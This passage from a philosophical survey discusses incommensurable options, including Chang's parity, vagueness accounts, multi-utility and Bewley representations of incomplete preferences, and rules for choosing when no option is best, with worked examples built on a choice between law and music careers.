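Broome intends the collapsing principle to hold for all comparatives, including "heavier", and Dorr and colleagues give a counterexample. Suppose someone is soldering a 5-kilogram bronze crown onto a 100-kilogram bronze statue, and at some point it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue. The original bronze is not heavier than the statue, and it is not determinately false that the statue is heavier than the original bronze. By the collapsing principle, the statue weighs more than 100 kilograms. The same reasoning, applied to the statue and all the bronze including the crown, implies that the statue weighs less than 105 kilograms. Only part of the crown would then belong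 to the statue, which is absurd. Philosophers have proposed repairs, but these are also controversial.

Vagueness could still explain the two careers even if Broome's argument fails. Chang's main objection to this explanation is that people may settle borderline cases arbitrarily, but not hard comparisons. Suppose Jack and Jill must each sort Herbert, a borderline case, as bald or not bald, and nothing depends on the result. Jack could toss a coin, and if Jill sorted Herbert differently, they would not really disagree. A coin toss would be out of place if they had to decide whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, and they would have something to argue about if they reached different verdicts.

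Chang is right that weighing one kind of creativity against another isn't just deciding how to use a word. A defender of vagueness can reply that evaluative words differ from "bald" in this respect, because people can go on arguing about their borderline cases. Chang says this would require a new account of vagueness. Her demand is reasonable, but her own view requires a new account of comparison, so the objection is not decisive.

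If vagueness is the right explanation, someone who chooses music makes no clear mistake, because music is not determinately worse. But she also cannot be sure she has chosen well, and neither more research nor closer thought about the word "better" will remove the indeterminacy.

### The case from ordinary language

Dorr and colleagues reject Broome's argument but accept his conclusion that no options are incommensurable. They think the logic of comparative words guarantees that, if two things can be assessed for goodness, one is at least as good as the other. They make the same claim about "healthier", "more beautiful" and every other comparative.

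Dorr and colleagues argue against incommensurability partly on the evidence that people readily infer "Kyle's paper is better than Taylor's" from "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's". If papers could be incommensurable, this would be a bad inference, because it could be that neither paper is as good as the other. Someone might defend incommensurability by saying that speakers use comparatives only when they assume the things are comparable. Dorr and colleagues test this by putting a comparative in an "if" clause, where assumptions normally survive. For example, "Even if Sue stops smoking, she will have many risk factors" still assumes that Sue smokes. But "Even if Taylor's paper is as good as Kyle's, she will only get an A−" sounds fine to someone who suspects the papers are too different to rank, which suggests that the comparative doesn't carry an assumption of comparability.

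Their other main argument uses a chain of careers. Suppose two clarinet careers that differ by $10 a year are both incommensurable with some legal career. For other pairs of clarinet careers $10 a year apart, there should also be a legal career incommensurable with both. A long chain would then connect terrible careers to excellent ones, with each career incommensurable with the next. Somewhere in the chain, a career that is not good must be next to one that is good. But a good career seems to be better than one that is not good, so those two careers are not incommensurable.

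Carlson and Risberg (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, respond to the arguments that rely on this last principle, that a good thing is always better than one that is not good. One possible defence is that some careers in the chain are neither determinately good nor determinately not good. These could separate the clearly good careers from the clearly bad ones, so that no good career would be next to a clearly bad one. The defender must then accept vagueness in "good" as well as incommensurability, but Raz already accepts both.

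The evidence about inference is harder to dismiss, since people do reason as if "not as good" meant "worse". But it would not make the choice between law and music any easier. Dorr and colleagues suggest that apparent incommensurability is really a matter of borderline cases of vague words, so the chooser would know that one career was at least as good as the other but could not determine which.

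### Incomparability

Raz accepts the argument's premises and conclusion. He also assumes that "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only ways two options can compare, so he infers that the careers are incomparable. Chang calls this assumption the Trichotomy Thesis.

Raz holds that reason permits choosing either of two incomparable options, but Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, considers incomparability a more serious problem. If choosing an option is justified only when it is at least as good as the alternative, nobody could justify choosing either of two incomparable careers. If such cases were common, people would make most of their choices without the guidance of reason. That would be unwelcome, but it doesn't show that the careers are comparable.

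### Parity

Chang accepts the small-improvement argument but rejects the Trichotomy Thesis. She asks us to imagine someone who recognizes only "better" and "worse", and so counts equally good things as incomparable. This person has overlooked a way things can compare. Chang thinks people who recognize only "better", "worse" and "equally good" have also overlooked one, which she calls parity.

Chang's case for parity relies on what she calls the chaining argument. Suppose neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and they are not equally creative. Imagine a sculptor just like Michelangelo but slightly worse in one respect, another slightly worse than that one, and so on down to a hopeless sculptor called Talentlessi. Mozart is plainly more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. Chang thinks that if two very different things are comparable, a small change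 to one of them in a single respect cannot make them incomparable. It follows that Mozart is comparable with the sculptor one step above Talentlessi, with the next one, and eventually with Michelangelo. Since none of the three familiar relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, there must be a fourth relation, which Chang calls parity.

Chang admits that small changes can sometimes make incomparable things comparable. Suppose we cannot weigh one person's well-being against another's, so that one situation is better than another only if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Ann has 10 units of well-being and Ben has 9 in one situation, while Ann has 9 and Ben has 10 in another. The situations are incomparable. But if Ann's 9 rises to 10, the second situation becomes better than the first. Chang therefore restricts her principle to values that people can balance against each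 other.

Even with this restriction, the principle is open to doubt. Suppose there are several acceptable ways of balancing musical against sculptural creativity. They could all rank Mozart above Talentlessi but differ in how they rank Mozart and Michelangelo. The chain up from Talentlessi would then contain a first sculptor whose ranking against Mozart differed between them, and a believer in incomparability could say that comparability stops there.

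In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) argues that the chaining argument looks like a sorites, a type of fallacy that exploits vague words. Someone with £1 is not rich, and one more pound never seems to make anyone rich, but it doesn't follow that someone with a million pounds is not rich. Chang had argued that Mozart and Michelangelo are not a borderline case of "more creative". Elson replies that they could be clearly incomparable even if the boundary between comparable and incomparable pairs were vague. Chang's principle that a small change can't make a comparable pair incomparable would then seem true for the same reason that it seems true that one pound can't make anyone rich. If the boundary is sharp instead, some small change does make a comparable pair incomparable, so the principle is false. Elson concludes that the chaining argument gives believers in incomparability no new reason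 to change their minds. He is right, but as he acknowledges, this doesn't rule out parity.

Chang also has to explain what parity is. She describes it as a difference in value that favours neither option, and compares it to the distance between London and Glasgow, which is the same in either direction. Carlson (2007), in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, objects that one thing can have more value than another, but London can't have more distance than Glasgow. He proposes a definition that uses only "better than". Suppose the lawyer's salary rises until the legal career is better than it was but still not better than the musical career, and anything better than this improved legal career would be better than the musical one. Carlson counts the original two careers as on a par because such an option exists, and he allows for similar options reached by making a career worse.

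This makes parity less mysterious and explains why it is not transitive. The legal career may be on a par with music both before and after the raise, but the two versions of the legal career are not on a par with each other, because the better-paid one is better. But Carlson uses the chaining argument to show that options related in this way are comparable. Someone who rejects that argument can accept that careers fit Carlson's pattern and still call them incomparable.

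If the careers are on a par, Chang thinks the chooser may still be able to justify her choice, because the careers are comparable. Chang has since argued that people can settle such choices by committing to one option.

### Parfit's imprecise equality

Derek Parfit offers another way to keep the careers comparable. In his example, two poets and a novelist are competing for a literary prize. The Novelist is no better and no worse than the First Poet, while the Second Poet has a slight edge over the First. Parfit thinks the Second Poet need not be better than the Novelist, because the First Poet and the Novelist may be only imprecisely equal. He accepts the premises of the small-improvement argument but thinks its conclusion rules out only precise equality.

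Parfit denies that the imprecision comes from ignorance or from vague concepts. Someone who knew all the facts would know that the comparison was imprecise. Chang reads him as saying that each of the three familiar relations can hold precisely or roughly, which would make six relations. She thinks parity is different because it isn't a rough version of equality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says Parfit's idea is too elusive to pin down exactly how it differs from hers. In practice, the judges could reasonably give the prize to the First Poet or the Novelist, and they would not have to change their decision if the Second Poet replaced the First.

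### Rabinowicz's permissible preferences

Rabinowicz explains parity in terms of what it is rational to prefer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that one option is better than another if and only if rationality requires people to prefer it, and that two options are on a par if and only if rationality permits people to prefer either one. Rationality therefore requires everyone to prefer the legal career with the raise to the one without it. But one rational person may prefer music to both legal careers, and another may prefer both to music. Since a preference for music was already permissible, a small raise for the lawyer can leave it permissible.

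His approach allows for many more than four value relations. Someone comparing two options may prefer the first, prefer the second, be indifferent, or have none of these attitudes. Rationality may permit or forbid each of these four responses but must permit at least one, so there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible combinations.

Dorr and colleagues object to one of these combinations, in which rationality permits people to prefer x to y or to be indifferent, but permits no other attitude. On Rabinowicz's account, x is at least as good as y if rationality requires people to have one of these two attitudes. So in this case x counts as at least as good as y and the reverse does not hold, yet x isn't better than y, because nobody is required to prefer it. This is strange, because "better" ordinarily means "at least as good, but not the other way round". Rabinowicz seems willing to accept it. The problem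 does not arise for the two careers, because rationality permits people to prefer either one.

If Rabinowicz is right, two careers can be on a par even if everyone who chooses between them has complete preferences. One person might rank music first and another might rank law first, and each could maximize a utility function. Raz's version of the argument would then show that the careers have no single correct ranking, but not that any rational agent violates completeness. To show that a rational agent can violate completeness, a critic needs de Sousa's version, in which someone prefers neither option even after one is slightly improved. The woman with the coffee and the tea seems to have such preferences, and she isn't obviously irrational.

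## Describing incomplete preferences with several utility functions

A utility function gives each option a number, and any two numbers are equal or one is higher. So no single utility function fits the woman with the coffee and the tea, who neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. Economists describe such preferences with several utility functions at once.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had already conceded that people may be unable to say which of two options they prefer. They thought a theory without completeness would need a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but did not develop one, as Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) recall in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*.

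### Two careers and two functions

A multi-utility representation of an agent's preferences is a set U of utility functions such that, for any options x and y,

x ⪰ y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U.

The notation "x ⪰ y" means that the agent weakly prefers x to y, that is, finds x at least as desirable as y. She strictly prefers x to y if x scores at least as high on every utility function and higher on at least one. She is indifferent if the two tie on every function. If x scores higher on one function and y scores higher on another, she neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them.

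Suppose two functions describe someone choosing between Raz's two careers.

| | Law | Law with a raise | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 10 | 11 | 6 |
| u₂ | 5 | 6 | 9 |

Law with a raise scores higher than law on both functions, so she prefers it. Music scores lower than both law options on u₁ but higher than both on u₂, so she has no preference between music and either of them. These are the preferences in de Sousa's version of the small-improvement argument.

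An option is maximal if the agent prefers no available option to it, and optimal if it is at least as good as every available option. Law is not maximal, because she prefers law with a raise. Law with a raise and music are both maximal, but neither is optimal, because neither is at least as good as the other. In *Optimization and Maximization*, Gray gives an example with the same structure, in which the options are saving a human life and winning one of two sums of money.

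If preferences are complete, the maximal options and the optimal options are the same. If preferences are transitive but incomplete, any finite set of options still contains a maximal one but may contain no optimal one. The difference matters because, as Sen points out, people may have to choose before they have finished judging. It is a further question whether choosing a maximal option is enough to make them rational.

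### Why an average loses the gap

Averaging the two functions into one would misrepresent the chooser's preferences. Law and music would tie at 7.5 and law with a raise would score 8.5, so the average would rank law with a raise above music, although the chooser has no such preference.

Changing the weights does not help, because every weighting adds a preference that she does not have. If u₁ has weight w and u₂ has weight 1 − w, law scores 5 + 5w, law with a raise scores 6 + 5w, and music scores 9 − 3w. Music comes first if w is below 3/8, and law with a raise comes first if w is above 3/8. At 3/8 those two tie, but music beats law without the raise.

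The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Multiplying every u₂ score by 10 leaves her preferences unchanged, because each function still ranks the careers in the same order. But the averages become 30 for law, 35.5 for law with a raise and 48 for music, so music now ranks first.

An average does preserve her one preference, since it ranks law with a raise above law. It is an Aumann utility, a function that gives a higher number to whichever option the agent prefers and equal numbers to options between which she is indifferent. Dubra and colleagues note that maximizing an Aumann utility leads to a maximal option, whereas the whole set U identifies all of them. Maximizing the simple average selects only law with a raise, although music is also maximal.

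Some maximal options do not come first on any weighting. Suppose she could also become a legal adviser to an orchestra, which scores 7 on both functions. That job is maximal, because its u₂ score is higher than that of law with a raise and its u₁ score is higher than that of music. But its weighted score is always 7, while either law with a raise or music scores at least 7.875 whatever the weights.

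### How little a representation requires

Evren and Ok (2011), in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, developed the theory for options that need not be lotteries. Any preferences that are transitive and reflexive (every option is at least as desirable as itself) have a multi-utility representation.

The proof uses one function for each option z, which gives 1 to every option the agent weakly prefers to z and 0 to every other option. Suppose she weakly prefers x to y. If she also weakly prefers y to z, then by transitivity she weakly prefers x to z. So every function that gives 1 to y also gives 1 to x, and x scores at least as high as y on all of them. Conversely, suppose x scores at least as high as y on every function. The function for y gives 1 to y itself, so it must also give 1 to x, which means that she weakly prefers x to y.

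This works even for the car buyer who ranks cars by efficiency and uses acceleration only to break ties. No single function represents her complete preferences, but a large enough set does. However, the functions in that set have sudden jumps. For rankings of this kind, Aryal (2025), in *Coordinate-free utility theory*, finds that requiring continuity leaves only one function, apart from changes of scale. That function depends only on efficiency, so it cannot represent her tie-breaking. For less abrupt preferences, Evren and Ok describe the conditions for continuous functions as "surprisingly weak", except when the set has to be finite.

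The number of functions needed depends on the pattern of gaps in the preferences. Two are enough for the careers. But a tourist might like beaches, museums and good food, and weakly prefer one holiday to another if and only if it offers every one of these attractions that the other does. Two functions can't describe her preferences among six holidays if three each offer a different one of these attractions and the other three each offer a different pair.

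She needs at least three functions. Since she cannot rank the beach holiday against the one with a museum and food, some function must score the beach holiday higher. Likewise, some function must score the museum holiday above the one with a beach and food, and some function must score the food holiday above the one with a beach and a museum. No function can meet two of these requirements. Suppose one function scored the beach above museum-and-food and the museum above beach-and-food. Since museum-and-food scores at least as high as the museum, and beach-and-food at least as high as the beach, the beach would score higher than itself. Mathematicians call the smallest number of rankings needed to represent an order its dimension.

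Aryal also shows how to find every admissible function without asking the agent about lotteries. He treats each preference as a favourable trade, such as swapping law for law with a raise, and admits every function that counts no favourable trade as a loss. With only the three careers, the admissible functions include any that score law with a raise at least as high as law, whatever number they give to music.

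It is therefore easy to find a set of utility functions that describes someone's incomplete preferences, and finding one isn't evidence that she has those functions in mind. The ones and zeros in the proof certainly don't correspond to separate values.

### Adding lotteries

So far the functions show only how options rank. Lotteries make the sizes of utility differences meaningful, as they do for a single utility function. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) adapted von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory to agents with incomplete preferences. He kept independence and used a weak form of continuity: if an agent prefers a lottery between x and y over z, however small the chance of x, then she does not prefer z over y. With finitely many prizes, these conditions guarantee an Aumann utility that values lotteries by their expected utility.

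Aumann reported in a 1964 correction to his article that one of its further theorems was false as stated, but that it holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences or if the continuity assumption is stronger. More importantly for people with gaps in their preferences, an Aumann utility does not show where those gaps are.

Dubra and colleagues solved this problem for compact sets of prizes, such as any finite set or all sums of money from zero to a million dollars. They assumed that preferences are reflexive and transitive, and that they satisfy the independence axiom and a slightly stronger continuity axiom than usual. This continuity axiom applies when one sequence of lotteries approaches lottery p and another approaches lottery q. If the agent weakly prefers each lottery in the first sequence to its counterpart in the second, she must weakly prefer p to q.

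They prove that her preferences satisfy both axioms if and only if there is a set U of continuous functions such that she weakly prefers p to q exactly when the expected utility of p is at least as high as that of q under every function in U.

Suppose the chooser compares a 1% chance of the legal career with a 1% chance of the musical career, and the other 99% is the same in both lotteries. The chance of law is worth 0.04 more on u₁ and 0.04 less on u₂. She still has no preference, so lowering the stakes does not give her one. But she does have preferences about some lotteries. A coin toss between law with a raise and music has expected scores of 8.5 and 7.5, so she prefers it to the job with the orchestra.

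The proof treats a move from one lottery to another as a direction in space. Independence and continuity ensure that the moves the agent accepts form a closed cone, a solid region that spreads out from a point and includes its own surface. Any move she does not accept lies outside the cone, so a flat surface can separate it from the cone. That surface corresponds to a utility function for which the move lowers expected utility, while no accepted move does. U is the set of all such functions.

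Dubra and colleagues also prove a new form of uniqueness, in which two sets represent the same preferences exactly when they generate the same closed collection of functions by adding constants and forming weighted sums with no negative weights. Adding the average of u₁ and u₂ to the set therefore leaves her preferences unchanged, though replacing the set with the average does not. Any lottery that does at least as well as another on both functions also does at least as well on their average, so the added function imposes no new condition.

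Even without completeness, no set of expected utility functions can represent the preferences of the truthful doctor, who cares first about how likely she is to lie and only then about her patient's years of life. Suppose one lie would give him five more years and another would give him six. She would rather have a small chance of telling him the truth, and otherwise tell the five-year lie, than tell the six-year lie for certain. This is true however small the chance is, because any chance of telling the truth makes lying less likely. Continuity, which any such representation requires, then implies that she weakly prefers the five-year lie to the six-year lie. But she strictly prefers the six-year lie, since she lies either way and he lives longer.

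Dubra and colleagues had asked whether a weaker continuity axiom would be enough for a representation. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) gave part of the answer in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*. They studied mixture continuity, which concerns only cases like the doctor's, where the chance of one prize shrinks to nothing. This axiom is necessary for a representation, and it is sufficient when there are finitely many prizes, but not when there are infinitely many. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) applies the finite-dimensional theorem to incomplete preferences in a quantum setting.

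### Bewley's model with many probabilities

People may also have gaps in their preferences because they do not know how likely outcomes are. In *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986), Bewley modelled this with one utility function and a set of probability functions.

Suppose a legal career is worth 10 if the economy booms and 4 if it slumps, while a musical career is worth 7 either way. The chooser thinks the chance of a boom is somewhere between 40% and 70%. The expected utility of law is between 6.4 and 8.2, a range that includes 7, so she has no preference between the careers. A raise in the legal salary worth 0.5 changes the range to 6.9–8.7, which still includes 7, so she still has no preference. A raise worth 1 changes it to 7.4–9.2, which is entirely above 7, so she prefers law.

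Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009) state a version of Bewley's theorem in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*. Its conditions are that an agent's preferences between acts are reflexive, transitive and continuous, satisfy independence and are not all indifference. She must also weakly prefer one act to another if its result is at least as good whatever happens, and her preferences must be complete over acts whose results do not depend on what happens. These conditions hold if and only if there are a utility function and a closed, convex set of probability functions such that she weakly prefers one act to another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high on every probability function in the set. The set is unique, and the utility function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

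The condition about acts with fixed results separates this chooser from the one described by u₁ and u₂. This chooser can rank a legal career in a boom above a musical one, and a musical one above a legal career in a slump, so her gap would disappear if she learned what the economy would do. The chooser described by u₁ and u₂ would still have a gap if she knew everything about both careers. Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012), in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, call the first kind of gap indecisiveness in beliefs and the second indecisiveness in tastes. Only indecisiveness in tastes fits Raz's claim that there may be no comparison left to discover.

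Both models require agreement among all the functions. A more permissive rule would count x as at least as good as y if at least one function did. This makes every pair comparable but can violate transitivity. For example, law is at least as good as music under u₁, and music is at least as good as law with a raise under u₂, but law is not at least as good as law with a raise under either function. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) traces work on both rules and on preferences that may be neither complete nor transitive.

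Another variation lets some probabilities matter less than others, so that a probability that seems unlikely blocks a preference only if the loss under it is large. But *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) observes that such preferences are transitive only if they are Bewley preferences, in which each probability either blocks a preference whenever there is any loss under it or never blocks one.

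### What the functions stand for

If each function measured a different value, such as income or fulfilment, the chooser's preferences would have far too many gaps. She would prefer one career to another only if it were at least as good in every respect. If music is more fulfilling than law, no raise could make her prefer law, however small the difference in fulfilment.

More plausibly, each function is an acceptable way of weighing all the values together. Suppose law offers 12 more units of income than music and 8 fewer units of fulfilment. If u₁ gives a unit of fulfilment the same weight as a unit of income and u₂ gives it double, law is ahead by 4 on u₁ and behind by 4 on u₂, as in the table. A raise worth one unit of income leaves law ahead by 5 on u₁ and behind by 3 on u₂, so her preferences still don't rank law against music. A raise worth five units puts law ahead on both, so she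 prefers it.

On this reading, a gap in preferences comes from utility functions that weight values differently, which explains why having several values need not produce a gap. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) gives the example of a shopper who is indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges, although apples and oranges differ in kind.

The functions could also describe someone who has not made up her mind. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) says that an agent reserves judgment when her functions conflict, and *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) treats the preferences on which they agree as the ones she is confident about. She may also have preferences beyond these. For example, she might value each lottery at the lowest sure sum that any of her functions ranks equal to it. This interpretation suits Jeffrey's view that an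 agent could fill the gaps in her preferences, but it fits Raz's view less well, since his chooser may have finished deliberating.

The theorems start from preferences, and the same preferences could come from any of these sources, so the theorems don't support one reading over the others. To find out which reading is right, one would have to ask why the chooser has no preference, and whether more thought or a larger raise would give her one.

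### Parity and incomparability

The set U does not distinguish parity from incomparability either. Whether law and music are on a par or incomparable, some functions in U rank law higher and others rank music higher. Broome's supporters can also interpret these functions as the different acceptable weighings that make "better" vague.

The set of utility functions shows whether a large enough raise would put law ahead, which is relevant to Carlson's definition of parity. But unless the chaining argument works, this doesn't show that the original careers are comparable.

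Rabinowicz's theory gives the functions a more definite meaning if each one represents preferences that a rational person may have. But two options are then on a par whenever the functions conflict over them, so no options can be incomparable. To allow for incomparability, one would have to replace the functions with rankings that can leave some pairs of options unranked. Two options could then be called incomparable if every permissible ranking leaves them unranked.

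## How to choose when no option is best

A rule that requires people to choose an optimal option can leave them with nothing they may choose. The woman with the two utility functions has two options left, music and law with a raise. Neither is optimal, but if she refuses to decide, she will have no career at all. Philosophers disagree about whether she may take either one, and about what could justify her choice.

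### Sen's rule and Buridan's ass

Sen holds that a person may choose any maximal option, partly because she can't always finish judging the options before she has to decide. He defended the rule again in *Consequential Evaluation and Practical Reason* (2000).

Buridan's ass, the donkey in a philosophical story, starves between two haystacks because it cannot decide which to eat. If the stacks were equally good, both would be optimal, and a donkey that insisted on the best could eat from either. Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, supposes instead that one stack is probably larger or more luscious but the donkey can't work out which. Starving is worse than eating from either stack, so the donkey should eat from one of them.

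Sen calls the donkey's gap tentative because more information would close it. He thinks other gaps are assertive, meaning that they remain when the reasoning is finished. He imagines Ashraf, an opponent of terrorism who can prevent either the destruction of the ancient city of Nineveh or the killing of a thousand people elsewhere, but not both. Ashraf might conclude that neither outcome is at least as good as the other. He may then prevent either, but he may not let something worse than both happen instead, such as the destruction of all of Iraq. Sen's logical point is that "x is at least as good as y" and "y is at least as good as x" can both be false, so a gap in a ranking need not mean that someone has failed to answer a question. This point holds even if, as many people would say, the thousand lives obviously come before Nineveh.

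The story of the donkey that starves between two stacks of hay shows only that nobody should accept an option worse than all the others just because she can't rank the others. Someone can agree with that and still deny that the donkey has any justification for choosing the left stack over the right. Whether there is a justification hardly matters with hay, but it matters when someone loses out because of the decision.

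In *Problems of Incommensurability*, Boot describes a health budget that can treat only 500 of 1,000 patients. Half of the patients have a serious form of a disease, and treatment would give each of them one extra quality-adjusted year of life. The other half are less ill but would gain two such years each. Treating the first group meets the greater need, but treating the second produces 1,000 quality-adjusted years instead of 500. If the second group gained only a few days more than the first, the first group's greater need would settle the choice in its favor. When the gain is twice as large, Boot argues, reason cannot determine how much weight to give need against benefit, so the justification for either decision is incomplete.

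Sen's rule permits the officials to treat either group, but "we were allowed to choose the others" is a poor answer to a patient who goes untreated. A lottery would not solve the problem, because the officials would have to decide whether both groups should have the same chance. Boot is right that something is missing here, but he does not identify a better option that Sen's rule overlooks. His objection should therefore make the officials less confident in their decision, but it does not show that they broke any rule.

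### Picking, and settling for enough

Sometimes an arbitrary selection does no harm. Elson's *What Does Incommensurability Tell Us About Agency?* gives the example of a supermarket shelf with many identical cans of beans and a few dented ones. The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished choosing from picking. A shopper chooses, in their strict sense, when she takes an undented can over a dented one because she has more reason to take it. When she takes one of the identical undented cans, she is picking, because she has a reason to take that can but no more reason than to take any of the others.

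Picking is a poor model for the choice between law and music. A penny off one of the cans would settle which to buy, but adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary would not settle which career to pursue. Choosing law also means giving up a life in music, whereas the shopper loses nothing by leaving the other cans on the shelf.

Another approach is satisficing, or taking an option that is good enough without insisting on the best. The economist Herbert Simon proposed it as a description of how people cope with limited time and brainpower. When Elson buys fruit, for example, he gives the bananas a quick look, because comparing every one would take more effort than it saved, but he inspects avocados carefully, because a bruised one is almost useless. A shopper like this may still be trying to do as well as possible overall. The philosopher Michael Slote goes further and holds that someone can rationally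 settle for enough even when she could easily have more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of this view regard such moderation as a virtue.

Satisficing does not remove the gaps. Suppose the woman counts a career as good enough only if it is at least as good as being the orchestra's legal adviser, which scores 7 on both her functions. Law with a raise scores 11 and 6, and music scores 6 and 9, so neither qualifies, although neither is worse than the adviser's job. If she lowers the standard to 5 on both functions, every career qualifies, including law without the raise. Slote would then allow her to turn down the raise without a further reason. That is hard to accept unless she sees some merit in having less money, and then the raise may not improve the career for her.

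### Raz on reasons and the will

*Incommensurability and agency* (Raz, 1999) contrasts two conceptions of human action. On the rationalist conception, people typically do what they believe the strongest reasons support. On the classical conception, which Raz accepts, they typically choose among several options that reason makes eligible. An option is eligible if no alternative has stronger reasons behind it, so Raz permits the same options as Sen. But he thinks reasons only make options eligible, and the will then selects one.

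Raz also thinks such choices are normal. As Elson reconstructs the argument, only desires could rank most of the options that values leave unranked, but desires are not reasons, so reasons usually leave several options open. *Charity or char*, a review of Raz's work in Times Higher Education, gives the example of someone who, after a modest pay rise, could either give more to charity or employ a cleaner. On Raz's view, she could rationally do one today and still rationally do the other in exactly similar circumstances.

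The philosopher Donald Regan objected in 1997 that such a choice would be unintelligible to the person making it. If she hires the cleaner, her reasons explain what she likes about a clean house but not why she preferred it to giving the money away, because she also had reasons to give it away and did not think them weaker.

Raz accepts much of this. According to *Beyond Rationalism*, he concedes that a person's view of her reasons is normally not enough to explain the particular choice she makes, and that what she wants or wills has to supply the rest. This weakens his position less than Regan supposes. A shopper can't explain why she took this can of beans and not the next, but she understands what she is doing. Regan could reply that a career or a gift to charity matters more than a can of beans. But his own view is that one option may be better without our knowing it, and if the chooser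 can't tell which is better, her reasons explain her choice no more fully than they do on Raz's view.

Raz's account of the will has trouble explaining why it is irrational to choose against what one wants. He says that if a banana and a pear are both eligible and someone wants the banana, it would be irrational for her to take the pear. Chang (2012), in *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?*, asks what would make this irrational. If wanting the banana gives her an extra reason, Raz has abandoned his claim that wants are not reasons. If the extra reason is the creaminess that makes her want it, he has counted the creaminess twice.

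Chang thinks Raz probably means that wanting the banana, in this case, is like intending to have it. Someone who has settled on the banana would be inconsistent if she took the pear without a reason to change her mind. This seems sensible. Chang objects that it treats incomparable options just like equal ones, but Raz could reply that making the pear slightly riper would settle the choice if the fruits were equally good, and might not if they were incomparable.

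### Chang's demand for a comparison

Chang thinks that "not worse" is too weak a basis for a justified choice. Her view, which she calls comparativism, is that a choice is justified only if some positive relation holds between the options, such as one being better or the two being on a par. The chooser need not have compared them. One reason also doesn't have to outweigh another, since it may exclude the other altogether. Someone who refuses to count money as a reason to end a friendship with Eve can therefore accept comparativism.

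Chang says that if two options are incomparable, a person can only "plump" for one, which means going for it for no reason, outside the scope of practical reason. She finds it incredible that people take up careers this way. Someone who becomes a lawyer for the financial security seems to be acting on a reason, and is not much like someone who grabs at a branch while falling off a cliff. Chang concludes that hard choices are not choices between incomparable options.

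Chang argues against Sen's rule by analogy with the law. The law does not regulate how often people brush their teeth, so brushing twice a day is legal by default. She suspects that the rule appeals to people because they think of practical reason in the same way, as if whatever it did not forbid were justified. But practical reason covers everything people do intentionally, so no choice can be justified merely because it falls outside practical reason's jurisdiction.

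The analogy does not fit Raz's view well. There is no legal reason for or against brushing one's teeth twice, whereas someone choosing between law and music has strong reasons for each. Both careers may be much better than anything else open to her. If she becomes a musician because she loves playing, she has a reason for what she does, even though that reason does not make music better than law. Chang has to say that a reason can justify a choice only if it can be compared with the reasons on the other side. Raz denies this, so the analogy gives him no reason to change his mind.

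Chang must also explain what determines the result of a comparison. Suppose a philosophy department must choose between a candidate with great technical skill and one who is more enjoyable to learn from. Chang thinks the weights of these qualities depend on a more comprehensive value that has both as parts. Okapal (2010), in *Problematic Arguments for Comprehensive Values*, replies that she begs the question if she requires every acceptable theory to go beyond the values and circumstances of the choice. He prefers a view like W. D. Ross's, that people must balance competing principles by judgment. If Okapal is right, Chang could still require a comparison but would have to drop her explanation of its result.

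### Commitments and the reasons they create

If law and music are on a par, Chang's requirement is met, but the chooser still has no more reason to take one than the other. Chang distinguishes given reasons, which come from facts about the options, from will-based reasons, which a person creates by committing herself to an option. Elson compares the given reasons to the fence around a playground. People can create further reasons inside the fence, but nobody can create a reason to commit murder, which is outside it. Creating reasons is also optional, and Chang thinks many law students have simply drifted into law instead.

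Part of Chang's case rests on how people deliberate. When they decide that two options are equally good, they usually stop, since more thought would waste time. When they decide that neither is better but the two aren't equal, they often keep deliberating, and this doesn't seem foolish. Chang suggests that when they do, they are creating reasons as well as looking for them.

Elson offers a simpler explanation of why people keep deliberating, and it also covers cases in which one option already looks best. Before a trip to Texas, he found what seemed to be the best travel insurance, kept searching, and then bought that policy. The extra search made him surer that he was not making a costly mistake. People choosing a house or a career have much more to lose, so it is no surprise that they keep thinking.

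He also doubts that willing alone can create a reason. Someone who promises to pay a friend £10 acquires a reason to pay, but only because the promise changes the facts. Committing to music can change the facts too. If the woman pays for lessons and tells her family, she acquires ordinary given reasons to continue. To test whether a will-based reason is more than a preference, suppose she committed herself to music this morning and has done nothing about it yet.

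That afternoon, a law firm calls to ask for her decision. If she merely preferred music this morning, she can change her mind without having made a mistake. If she committed herself to music, Chang would say that she now has most reason to choose it. But if she can cancel the commitment whenever she likes, it binds her no more than an intention would, and Raz already explains why people should not abandon an intention for no reason. If she can't cancel it, Chang has to explain how one act of will created a reason that another cannot remove. It is also unclear how much the reason weighs. If the firm doubles its offer, whether music is still the better choice seems to depend on how firmly she is committed, which looks much like the strength of a preference.

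A commitment differs from a liking, because a person can commit herself to music on a morning when law appeals to her more. But she can also form an intention to pursue music on such a morning. Chang describes well how people make a career their own, though an intention and its consequences seem enough to explain it.

Her account also raises a problem for her case against incomparability. As Elson notes, the argument from deliberation does not depend on parity. If people can create reasons whenever their given reasons run out, they could also do so when choosing between incomparable options. They would then be acting on a reason and would not have to plump.

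### Anderson on what is owed

On Anderson's view, the daughter who must give up a friendship to save her dying mother should begin by asking what she owes each of them, rather than how good the options are. The answer depends on context, such as whether anyone else could help the mother and what the friend has come to rely on. The daughter can also appeal to higher-order goods, which concern how other goods fit together in a life. For instance, she may want to be someone whose family can depend on her.

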